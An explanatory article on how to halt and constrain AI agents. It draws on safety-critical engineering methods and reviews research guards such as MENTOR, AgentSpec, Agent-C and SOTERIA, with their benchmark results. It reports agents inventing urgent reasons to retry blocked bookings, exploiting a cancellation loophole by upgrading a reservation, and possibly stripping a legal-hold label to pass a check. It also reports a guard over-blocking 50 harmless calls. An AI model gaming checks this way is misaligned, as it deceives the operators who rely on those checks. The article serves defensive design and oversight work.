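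When OpenClaw can't cancel everything, it reports an error and lists how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it didn't. This is better than just reporting "stopped", because a user who saw that would probably not check further.

An agent's token remains valid after the agent stops, so it has to be cancelled separately. Otherwise, a background script with a copy of the token could go on deleting files. Cancelling the token at the service blocks the agent and any script that relies on that token, including scripts the user doesn't know about. But the harness may need the same token to complete or undo an unfinished change, so cancelling it first can leave that change half-made.

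The backup agent is fairly easy to stop because it isn't allowed to delegate work or schedule jobs. If it has kept to those limits, the harness only has to deal with the current call, the queue and the agent's access to the server.

### Safe states

An immediate halt can leave a change half finished. How the harness should handle this depends on the task's safe state, a condition in which no further harm occurs after the agent stops.

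| Task | A bad moment to halt | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old backups | Partway through a backup made up of many files, leaving a remnant that looks usable but can't be restored | Every backup is either whole or gone, and no deletion is running |
| Converting a customer database to a new format | After half the records, when neither the old program nor the new one can read them all | All records are in one format, and the program that reads it is running |
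| Booking the London trip | After sending a payment but before receiving confirmation | The outcome of every payment is known, and the user has a list of all bookings |

A state can be safe without meeting the goal. The backup server is safe at 800 GB before any deletion, at 640 GB after eight and at 560 GB after twelve, though none of these meets the goal. If the agent deletes one backup at a time, the harness can stop it safely between any two deletions.

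The database is safe only before or after the conversion. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole. If the conversion is a single transaction, halting it partway returns the records to the old format. If the agent took the customers' website offline for the conversion, someone still has to put it back online.

For the trip, a flight without a hotel can be a safe state until the free cancellation period ends, because the user can still book a hotel or cancel the flight. The agent should therefore report an interrupted booking promptly and include the cancellation deadline.

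Because of these differences, a harness needs to be able to stop in two ways, either by killing the current call at once or by letting it finish and starting nothing new. Killing the call was right for Yue's inbox, since each email was separate and she was losing more of them every second. For a payment, waiting for the confirmation is usually better, because cutting the connection doesn't cancel a payment the bank has already received.

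The developer should decide in advance which tools need time to finish and write the closing steps as a short, fixed program. If the model chose those steps itself, it could continue the task and call it tidying up. For the backups, the program would let the current deletion finish, discard the rest of the queue, measure the disk and list the backups that remain. It also needs a time limit, perhaps 30 seconds. If the deletion is still running then, the program should kill it and warn the user that the backup may be incomplete.

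## How safety-critical control systems are specified

A fault in aircraft brakes, railway signals or chemical plants can kill people, so engineers specify in advance the safe states of these systems and what a controller must and must not do. They look for commands that could cause harm, write a requirement to prevent each one, and sometimes translate the requirements into formulas that a program can check.

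### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps.

1. The engineers list the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries or a failed mission, and the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings.
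2. They draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it.
3. They go through the commands and work out when each one would create a hazard.
4. They look for reasons why the controller might do this, or why the process might fail to carry out a safe command.

In the third step, the engineers consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The handbook's example is an autobrake, a computer that can brake an aircraft's wheels automatically after landing.

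| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The crew has armed the autobrake, but it doesn't brake after landing | It must brake after landing if the crew has armed it |
| Given when harmful | It brakes during a normal takeoff | It must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It starts braking too long after touchdown | It must brake within a set number of seconds after touchdown |
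| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling fast | It must not release them before the aircraft slows to a set speed |

Each constraint reverses the unsafe action. The handbook leaves the number of seconds and the speed as "TBD" (to be determined), so someone who knows the aircraft has to supply them, much as a principal has to supply the 24 weeks in the backup request.

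The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. If the autobrake had separate commands for starting and stopping, the same fault would count as a stop command given too early. According to Leveson and Thomas, the Mars Polar Lander was lost through a fault of this kind. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, and the software shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface. No component had failed. The engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements didn't include them.

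Leveson and Thomas state that the four categories are provably complete, but an engineer can still overlook a situation in which one of them applies. Braking is necessary after landing and dangerous during takeoff, so the description of each unsafe command has to include the situation that makes it unsafe. This must be the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "The autobrake brakes during takeoff" is correct, while "because it believes the aircraft is landing" is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. By the same standard, an agent that deletes a backup under a hold has broken the rule even if it believed the hold had ended.

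The handbook also claims that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

### Sentences with a fixed form

The constraints in the table are written in ordinary English and can still be vague. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, a 2009 paper by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues from the engine maker Rolls-Royce, proposes five templates for writing requirements.

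| Type of requirement | Template | Example from an engine controller |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | The system shall … | Prevent the engine from spinning too fast |
| Triggered by an event | When … the system shall … | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, switch it on |
| Active in a state | While … the system shall … | While the aircraft is in flight, keep fuel flow above a set rate |
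| Response to something unwanted | If … then the system shall … | If the airspeed reading is faulty, use an estimate |
| For an optional feature | Where … the system shall … | Where there is overspeed protection, test it before the aircraft leaves |

Writers can combine the templates, as in these two requirements: "While the aircraft is on the ground, when the pilot commands reverse thrust, the system shall allow it" and "While the aircraft is in flight, if the pilot commands reverse thrust, then the system shall block it."

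Unwanted events have their own template because the engineers had found them to be a major source of missing requirements. Exception rules use this template. The backup request also lacked an exception rule, such as "If no remaining backup meets the rules for deletion, then the agent shall stop and report."

Mavin and colleagues tested the templates on 36 requirements from a European regulation for aircraft engines. Rewriting them produced 47 requirements and cut the average length from 36.9 words to 25.6. By the researchers' own count, none of the rewritten requirements were untestable, and there was less ambiguity and vagueness, though some of both remained. The templates can't help with an event that nobody thinks of, and the researchers warn that there is no evidence that the method found missing requirements other than some responses to unwanted events.

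NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) gives each requirement a mathematical meaning. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, explains that users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish. Each sentence has fields for the scope (usually a mode of operation), the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response.

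The timing field makes the writer settle questions that ordinary sentences leave open. Mavridou's *Let's speak FRETish* discusses a Lockheed Martin requirement for an autopilot to change state when its sensor data is not good. The wording leaves unclear whether the change must happen instantly or within some time limit, and whether "when" refers to the whole period of bad data or only to the moment it begins.

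FRET can't supply numbers that a requirement leaves out. *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of 146 requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the robot's clock in one requirement and 30 seconds in another, and "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These figures came from an expert's experience with the robot in the laboratory, and clarifying the requirements took about ten hours of discussion with that expert. Some requirements had to be split and others were duplicates, which left 117 distinct ones. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller grew to 42 after discussions with the manufacturer's experts and a study of the test cases.

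### Always, eventually and until

FRET translates its sentences into temporal logic. Linear temporal logic is the version most used for robot requirements, according to *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025). Formulas in this logic combine simple statements, such as "the brakes are on", with "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of states, one per step.

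- G *p* means "always *p*": *p* is true now and at every later step.
- F *p* means "eventually *p*": *p* is true now or at some later step.
- *p* U *q* means "*p* until *q*": *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that.

Mavridou shows how the tool translates the sentence "In cruising mode, the autopilot shall always satisfy if altitude_hold then maintain_altitude." FRET first identifies the type of sentence, which has a mode as its scope, no condition and the timing "always". It then looks up the general formula for that type, under which the response must hold at every step from entering the mode until leaving it. This simplifies to "at every step so far, if the system is in the mode, the response holds". Finally, FRET fills in the names:

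H(cruising → (altitude_hold → maintain_altitude))

The arrow means "if … then", and H means "at every step so far". FRET also produces a version about the future, with G in place of H. The version about the past suits a program that monitors a running system, because the program can evaluate it using only what has already happened.

If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually". "The agent shall report the deletion" would then allow the agent to put off the report indefinitely.

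Once requirements are in this form, a program can look for conflicts between them. In the Lockheed Martin example, the autopilot must go from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control, and from transition to its nominal state when the system is supported and the sensor data is good. Both conditions can hold at the same time, but the autopilot can't enter both states. A set of requirements is realizable if some controller could satisfy all of them whatever permitted inputs it receives. These two requirements are not realizable together until somebody decides which takes priority.

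### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both formally. If an execution violates a safety property, some finite beginning of it already contains a violation that no continuation can repair. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

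"The train never passes a red signal" is a safety property, because no later event can undo a violation. "The train eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A passenger who has waited ten hours can't prove that it has been violated, because the train might still come.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Consider the requirement that a train's doors stay closed until it stops. Written with U, it contains both:

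closed U stopped = (closed W stopped) and F stopped

W is a weaker "until" that also allows the doors to stay closed forever if the train never stops. The W part is a safety property that protects the passengers. F stopped is a liveness property that requires the train to stop eventually, which the engineer specifying the doors may not have intended to include.

If the requirement is that "the agent eventually finishes", a program watching the run can never establish a violation, because after 60 tool calls, or 60,000, the agent might still finish on the next one. Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because a violation can then be observed. For example, if the agent must finish or hand control back within 60 steps, anyone can tell after the sixtieth step whether it has done so.

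### The backup rules as formulas

For the backup clean-up, each tool call is one step, and the last state repeats forever after the run ends. The formulas use these statements:

- del(*i*): the agent's next call would delete backup *i*.
- age(*i*), hold(*i*) and use(*i*): the backup's age in weeks, whether it is under legal hold, and whether production is using it.
- clear(*i*): both checks of backup *i* have found nothing that protects it.
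- disk: the number of gigabytes in use.
- none: no remaining backup meets the rules for deletion.
- end: the run is over and the user has control again.

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and F≤60 means "within 60 steps".

| Rule | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Age | G(del(*i*) → age(*i*) > 24) | The agent never deletes a backup unless it is older than 24 weeks |
| Legal hold | G(del(*i*) → ¬hold(*i*)) | It never deletes a backup under legal hold |
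| Production | G(del(*i*) → ¬use(*i*)) | It never deletes a backup that production is using |
| Check first | ¬del(*i*) W clear(*i*) | It doesn't delete a backup until the checks have cleared it, which may never happen |
| Goal | F(end ∧ disk < 500) | Eventually the run is over with less than 500 GB in use |
| Budget | F≤60 end | The run is over within 60 calls |
| Exception | G((none ∧ disk ≥ 500) → F≤2 end) | If nothing more may be deleted and the server isn't under 500 GB, the run ends within two more calls |

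Only the goal is a liveness property. The others are safety properties, and the budget and the exception rule count as safety properties because both have deadlines. The check-first rule resembles many of the dressing robot's requirements, 70.1% of which specify that something must happen immediately or before something else.

The first four formulas apply to each backup separately. Farrell and colleagues note that FRET doesn't support first-order temporal logic, so it has no way to write "for every backup". The four rules for 40 backups would therefore take 160 formulas. In one of their case studies, they got around this with extra variables. Here a single variable could mean "the next call would delete some held backup", though other software would have to work out when that was true.

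The careful run from the first section, which ends after 46 calls with 560 GB in use, satisfies every formula except the goal. No run on this server can satisfy all seven formulas. A realizability check would reveal the conflict before the agent started, if it took protected backups into account.

This conflict disappears if the goal is changed to "eventually the run is over, and either less than 500 GB is in use or nothing more may be deleted". But a faulty connection could still use up all 60 calls before the twelve deletions were complete. The requirement can be met regardless of what the connection does only if it also allows the agent to hand the unfinished job back to the user.

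### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A monitor checks each proposed action while the system runs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can use only what has happened so far and the step about to happen. Schneider showed that every rule it can enforce is a safety property. It can't enforce a liveness property because no finite run violates one, so the monitor never reaches a step that it should block.

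A monitor that works by halting the agent can't enforce every safety property. "The server is under 500 GB within 60 calls" has a deadline, so a program can detect a violation after the sixtieth call, but halting the agent doesn't free any disk space. The monitor can enforce "The run finishes or control goes back to the user within 60 calls" by halting the run and returning control. A harness can therefore enforce a stopping rule from outside only if it can carry out at least one of the permitted endings by itself.

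Some rules can't be judged from a single run. One example is "nobody can learn from the agent's actions which backups are under legal hold." Testing this rule requires comparing the agent's actions with what it would have done if the holds had been different. According to Schneider's analysis, a monitor of this kind can't enforce such rules about the flow of information.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later studied monitors that can also drop or insert actions. These monitors can enforce more rules, including some that aren't safety properties. A harness that blocks one deletion and lets the agent carry on is dropping an action, which is much less disruptive than halting the run.

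### Events the controller can't prevent

A monitor can stop only the actions that pass through it. Ramadge and Wonham, who founded the theory of supervisory control in the 1980s, divided the events in a system into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. In a factory, the supervisor can prevent a machine from starting but not from breaking down.

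Suppose one machine puts finished parts into a tray with room for a single part, and a second machine takes them out. The first machine must never put a part into a full tray. Once it has started on a part, the supervisor can't stop it from finishing and dropping the part into the tray. The supervisor therefore has to keep the first machine from starting while the tray is full.

Under Ramadge and Wonham's general condition, a supervisor can enforce a rule exactly only if, after any permitted sequence of events, every uncontrollable event that could come next is also permitted. Otherwise, the supervisor has to enforce a stricter rule. They proved that there is always a least restrictive enforceable version, although it may forbid nearly everything.

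Suppose an agent deletes old backups, each deletion takes ten seconds, and production might start using any old backup at any moment. The rule is that no backup may be in use at any point during its deletion. A supervisor that controls only the agent can't stop production from opening a file halfway through, so it can guarantee the rule only by forbidding all deletions. Letting the supervisor first lock a backup against production would help more than any rewording of the rule, because production's use of that backup becomes controllable and the agent can then delete it safely.

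### Handing over to a simpler controller

An aircraft can't halt in flight when its controller is about to make a mistake. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex arrangement, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that is ready to take over. The complex controller performs better but is too complicated to verify fully. Engineers can verify that the simple one keeps the system safe. Separate decision logic monitors the system and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

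The decision logic needs a definition of the recovery region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits. It doesn't need information about how the complex controller works. The complex controller can issue any command that keeps the system in the recovery region. If the next command could take the system outside, the logic must switch to the simple controller before that command takes effect, because the simple controller may not be able to recover afterward.

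Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on that of the older Boeing 747. Under Simplex, the aircraft should fly only in conditions that the secondary controller can handle, which gives up some of the performance the sophisticated controller could provide. Engineers also have to calculate the recovery region in advance, which requires an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

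In the backup clean-up, the short closing program that finishes the current deletion and measures the disk plays a role like the simple controller's. Its recovery region excludes states in which a held backup has already been deleted.

### Where a system may operate and how it gives up

Designers of self-driving vehicles also specify where their guarantees apply. SAE International's standard J3016 defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. Tests of a system designed only for dry motorways in daylight would provide little evidence about how it would drive on a snowy street.

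The same standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car on the hard shoulder is usually safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, but a car with a failed steering motor may be unable to reach the shoulder. Some systems rely on a person to take over when they reach the limits of their domain, but a system at level 4 of the standard's scale must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help from a person.

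An operational design domain for the backup clean-up could require the record of legal holds to be available and up to date. If that record went offline, the agent would be outside its domain even though every delete command still worked. Its minimal risk condition would be that no deletion is running and the user has been told which checks the agent couldn't complete.

### What the methods need in advance

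These methods can provide a guarantee only if engineers know the set of possible actions in advance. Engineers using STPA analyze commands one by one, and an autobrake has few of them. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor likewise needs a list of events, sorted into those it can prevent and those it can't. The analysis doesn't cover commands added later. The backup agent has a small set of actions if its tools can only list, inspect, measure and delete, but not if it has a general shell.

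Engineers also need a model of the plant, which is the system being controlled. For an aircraft, the model comes from physics and flight tests, and engineers need it to calculate the recovery region for Simplex. For the two factory machines, it can be a small diagram showing which events may follow which. If the model is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real plant. A supervisor designed for a tray that holds two parts will let a tray that holds only one overflow, even though the proof was correct for the two-part tray.

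The quantities in the requirements have to be measurable, and the engineers have to be right about what the measurements indicate. On the Mars Polar Lander, the signal from the legs was supposed to indicate a landing, but it also appeared when the legs unfolded. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar possibility for the autobrake. When it releases and reapplies the brakes to prevent a skid, the wheel sensors can briefly read zero, and the autobrake could respond as if the aircraft had stopped. In the backup example, "old" was not measurable until somebody replaced it with 24 weeks. The disk reading and the file ages are measurable, and so are the holds if the company's records are accurate.

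Finally, the system needs a known safe state that it can reach from whatever state it is in. Railway signals can turn red when they lose power because a stopped train is usually safe, though a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving. A passenger jet has no such state in the air, so its engineers have to make sure some controller can bring it to a runway.

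## Turning written instructions into rules a program can check

Someone who knows temporal logic could write the seven formulas for the backup clean-up in an afternoon. A company's refund policy might need dozens, and few people who write such policies could tell whether the formulas matched the text. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore have a language model draft the rules and an ordinary program check each tool call against them.

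### From a sentence to a decision

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a short travel manual as its example. The agent must check the distance before it books anything and may not book a flight of less than 500 km. It may book business class only if the traveler has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat. It takes six steps to get from this manual to a decision about one tool call, and most of these systems share those steps in some form.

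1. Take the written policy and the list of the agent's tools.
2. Choose the events and arguments to track. Here they are distance checks and bookings, with the origin, destination and class of travel.
3. Translate each sentence into a rule about those events. The first sentence becomes ¬booked(*x*, *y*) W checked(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y* are the two cities, so no booking may come before a distance check for the same route.
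4. Review the rules by reading them, trying them on test cases, or both.
5. Label events as the agent works. A program can read a distance from a numeric field, but a reply in prose usually needs a language model to sort it into "under 500 km" or "500 km or more".
6. Before each call runs, allow it, block it or repair it. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same booking in economy.

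The variables in step 3 are easy to leave out when translating an instruction into a rule. A distance check for Toronto to Chicago must not allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Similarly, if a backup rule left out the backup number, one clean check would allow all sixteen deletions. FRET would need a copy of each rule for each of the 40 backups, but the newer systems need only one copy and fill in the number when a call arrives.

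### Two of the backup limits

"Delete only backups older than 24 weeks" is easy to turn into a rule. The agent's first call lists the backups with their ages, so the rule can check that each backup the agent tries to delete is more than 24 weeks old. The most likely mistake is to write "at least 24" instead of "more than 24", which would also let the agent delete a backup exactly 24 weeks old. A test case with a backup of that age would expose the mistake.

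"Delete no backup that production is using" is much harder to turn into a rule a program can check. "Using" could mean that production, the live system, has the file open, that it restored data from the file last night and may do so again, or that it would fall back on the file after a crash. Someone who runs production has to choose. If they choose the first meaning, the program still can't directly observe what production is doing, so the rule it applies is "delete a backup only if the latest check found that production did not have it open". Production could open the file a minute after that check.

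How a program checks the legal-hold limit depends on how the company keeps its records. If there is a yes-or-no field, the rule is as simple as the one about age. If the record is a note such as "keep for the Henderson matter", a model has to label it "held" or "not held", and it may sometimes return no label. When the label is missing, a rule that blocks deletion if the label is "held" would let the deletion through, while a rule that allows deletion only if the label is "not held" would stop it. In MENTOR's rule language, a missing field counts as empty, and whoever drafts a rule has to state that the rule requires an earlier lookup.

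### Finding the rules nobody wrote

Translation starts from a policy's existing sentences, so it can't supply a limit that the policy leaves out. Hazard analysis can help find missing limits. Engineers use one such method, STPA, on aircraft brakes to check for four ways a command can be unsafe, and the same four checks apply to an agent's delete tool.

| How the call is unsafe | On the staging server | Possible rule |
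|---|---|---|
| Not made when needed | The agent stops with eligible backups left, and the disk later fills up | End the run only when no eligible backup remains, or report which ones do |
| Made when harmful | It deletes a backup under legal hold | Delete only after a check has found no hold |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It deletes a backup 30 calls after checking it, when production has started using it | Repeat the production check immediately before each deletion |
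| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A halt leaves half of a backup made up of many files | Finish the current deletion, or mark the backup as incomplete |

The third row adds a rule that the original limits lack. The careful run makes all its checks before the first deletion, so some results are old by the time it acts on them. Repeating the production check for the twelve eligible backups would raise the total from 46 calls to 58, within the budget of 60. This would shorten the dangerous interval between check and deletion but not remove it.

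The analysis has to cover every tool the agent has. If one of them can edit file labels, the agent could remove a "legal hold" label and then pass a check that reads the labels correctly.

### Rules for a single call

AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, gives each rule a trigger, a condition and an enforcement action. For the backups, the trigger could be a delete command, the condition could be that the backup is at most 24 weeks old, and the enforcement action could be to refuse the command. Conditions can also refer to earlier calls and their results. People write the rules by hand, although AgentSpec also lets a language model generate them from examples.

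Three research groups have compared AgentSpec with their own systems, each writing its own AgentSpec rules. AgentSpec usually reduced violations, but by very different amounts. The groups had little reason to make a competing system perform as well as it could, so the comparisons may understate what AgentSpec can do.

Amazon Web Services sells a version of the pipeline in its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore. A developer describes a limit in ordinary English, and the service drafts a rule in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A gateway outside the agent then checks each tool call against these rules. A Cedar rule can refer to the requester, the action, the target, and any other facts the gateway supplies. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it.

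Refusal by default stops the backup agent from using compression, even if nobody thought to forbid it. But Cedar doesn't remember earlier requests, so "Check for a legal hold before deleting" works only if other software records the checks and passes the results along with each delete request.

Another option is to build the limits into the tools. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for agents that extract chemical recipes from scientific papers. The software turns a formal description of the subject into tools, and the agent can add to the database only through those tools. A call that breaks a constraint returns a structured explanation, which the agent can use to correct the call. Similarly, a delete tool for the staging server could check for the legal hold and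 block the deletion. This protects the backups only if the agent has no other way to delete files.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which is built for rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. In the paper's main example, a shop's agent has to identify a customer before it looks up an order. The rule also requires that the customer lookup succeeded, that the order exists and that it belongs to that customer.

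The agent's trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C can query the shop's database directly. This assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime. That assumption may be reasonable when checking who owns an order, but not when checking whether production is using a backup.

A language model writes a tool call one token, or short piece of text, at a time. With an open-weight model, which users can run themselves, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to check whether the partly written call can still comply with the rules. If it can't, Agent-C goes back and generates that part again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities of every possible next token, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole noncompliant call and requests another. After a set number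 of failures, it substitutes a call that only records an error.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through complies with the rules. An agent that does nothing also complies, so they also report the number of tasks completed. They used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and added 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. They wrote the rules for Agent-C and AgentSpec themselves and gave DynaGuard, a model that judges each call, the policy in English.

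On average, open-weight models followed the policy in 37.8% of cases without a guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed while following the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

A guard can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 25.5% with no guard, 9.6% with DynaGuard, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. Violations fell with DynaGuard partly because the agent got less done.

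### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that receives only a refusal often repeats the call. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misread the manual as requiring the user to confirm every step. AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of another task, but it didn't suggest an economy seat, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

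MENTOR works out which calls are still useful by treating the run as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a tool call, then the environment determines the result, such as whether a distance is above or below 500 km or whether a booking succeeds. Before any run, a program builds a graph of the game's possible positions and marks two kinds of call at each of the agent's turns. Unsafe calls break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and progressing calls help to fulfill a duty that is still open.

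At the start of the travel task, booking anything or ending the run is unsafe, and checking the distance is progress. Once the distance check returns 700 km, booking a flight is progress. After the airline has confirmed the booking, the agent may end the run.

The graph deals with the order of calls. A solver handles arguments such as the class of travel, and if the agent proposes a forbidden value, the solver looks for a permitted one. This kind of repair needs care with deletions. If a user asks to delete a particular backup that turns out to be under legal hold, deleting a different old backup would follow the rules but would not be what the user asked for.

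The separate labeling model reads the task before the first call and records facts such as "urgent: false". Without a guard, agents whose business-class booking failed often made up an urgent reason and tried again. MENTOR blocks this by requiring the reason to come from the user's request.

Anand and colleagues tested the system on MANTRA, a benchmark with 191 tasks in four domains. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rules, and the AgentSpec rules came from the same process. The success rates below are simple averages, calculated from the published results of four open-weight models in each domain. A success means the agent completed the task and followed the manual. The times are for one model, Gemma 4, in one domain.

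| Guard | How it decides | Average success | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% | 0.64 |
| DynaGuard | A model judges each call | 36% | 2.63 |
| Progent | A program applies rules that a model can rewrite during the run | 46% | 34.47 |
| AgentSpec | A program applies fixed rules | 51% | 0.64 |
| MENTOR, advice in text | A program applies fixed rules and suggests a next call | 65% | 0.75 |
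| MENTOR, adjusted tokens | As above, and also makes unsafe calls harder to generate | 63% | 0.99 |

MENTOR's advantage over AgentSpec did not hold in every case. With Qwen3.6, one of the four models, AgentSpec scored 84% in the Operations domain and MENTOR scored 79%. The gains for commercial models also varied. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five attempts on 34% of the airline tasks without MENTOR and 61% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks. The labeling model cost at most 1.2 cents per task, and drafting the rules required a $100-a-month subscription.

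If "get the server under 500 GB" is a duty, MENTOR won't let the agent finish at 560 GB, even if nothing more may be deleted. A completion judge whose only condition is the 500 GB target has the same problem. In the MANTRA tests, MENTOR stopped refusing after 25 calls. Anand and colleagues point out that the formula must include any permitted exception, so the duty would need the words "or nothing more may be deleted".

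MENTOR acts only on tool calls. It can stop the agent from ending the run before calling a reporting tool, but it can't check whether the report is true.

### Checking a plan before the first call

MENTOR advises the agent one step at a time. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the agent to write out a plan with all its branches, which a program verifies before the agent uses any tool.

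Each tool has a contract, which for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method and guarantee a confirmation number in return. Separate policy rules cover sequences of calls. One requires an airline's agent to confirm, before canceling a trip, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it.

Suppose the agent plans to look up a reservation, calculate how long ago the customer made it, and cancel it if that was 24 hours ago or less. The verifier checks every path through the plan, finds one that reaches the cancellation without the check for flown segments, and rejects the plan with an explanation. The agent then has eight more attempts to fix the plan. If none fully succeeds, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan, and a monitor still checks each call against the contracts and policy rules.

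The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck. For the backups, a plan might include the branch "if all sixteen candidates are clear, delete them" but no branch for the case where some are protected. The verifier would reject that plan, and the agent would have to add an exception rule before deleting anything. The verifier also rejects plans that loop back to an earlier step, which rules out "keep deleting until the server is under 500 GB".

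He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Guard | Completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | 11 | $0.32 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 7 | $0.34 |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0 | $0.80 |
| Retail (114) | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | 17 | $0.37 |
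| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 13 | $0.38 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | 0 | $0.64 |
| Files and documents (43) | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | 34 | $0.97 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 30 | $0.93 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | 0 | $0.43 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear because the researchers counted violations using the same rules the monitor enforces, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. If a rule was missing or wrong, both the monitor and the count would miss the violation.

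The rise in completed tasks is more informative. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. The plan specified which change to make and when, so much of the improvement came from guidance rather than blocking. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and Opus might have needed less help at a higher setting.

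On the file tasks, by contrast, Opus completed 13 of the 43 without a guard and 8 with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations. But many of the violations on these tasks were omissions, such as not reading a file back after writing it, so a user might have been happy with some of the results that had violations.

The benefit is less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. For this model, He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. There were 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified plan, and 12 once the plan was divided into reusable parts. Adding the monitor reduced violations to zero and raised success from 50% to 60%.

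One airline case shows how a faithful translation of a policy can preserve a loophole. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation, and GPT-5.4 mini first upgraded it to business class, which is one of the policy's grounds for cancellation. The benchmark gave the agent full credit, but He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. However, their own rule only requires that some earlier lookup showed business class, so an agent could apparently satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirming that no segment had been flown. An agent that removed a "legal hold" label before checking a backup would be using the same kind of workaround.

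### When a model checks the constraints

RunAgent, from Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), takes a plan written in ordinary English with a few keywords such as IF, GOTO and FORALL. The researchers included FORALL because they found that models told to do something for every item in a list often stop partway. For the backups, FORALL would make the software work through all sixteen candidates.

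A language model derives the constraints from the task and its details rather than from the plan. It is instructed to break each requirement into single conditions and add any others the task implies. After each step, one model call explains whether the result breaks a constraint, and a second uses that explanation to decide whether it does. The software repeats a failed step with the explanation attached.

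RunAgent's base model was GPT-4o, which is now old. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o alone gave the expected answer 58.3% of the time. RunAgent reached 75.4% without checking constraints and 81.1% when it checked them. Both did poorly on trip planning, where RunAgent reached 14.7% and GPT-4o alone reached 3.1%. Srivastava and colleagues measured correct answers but didn't count constraint violations.

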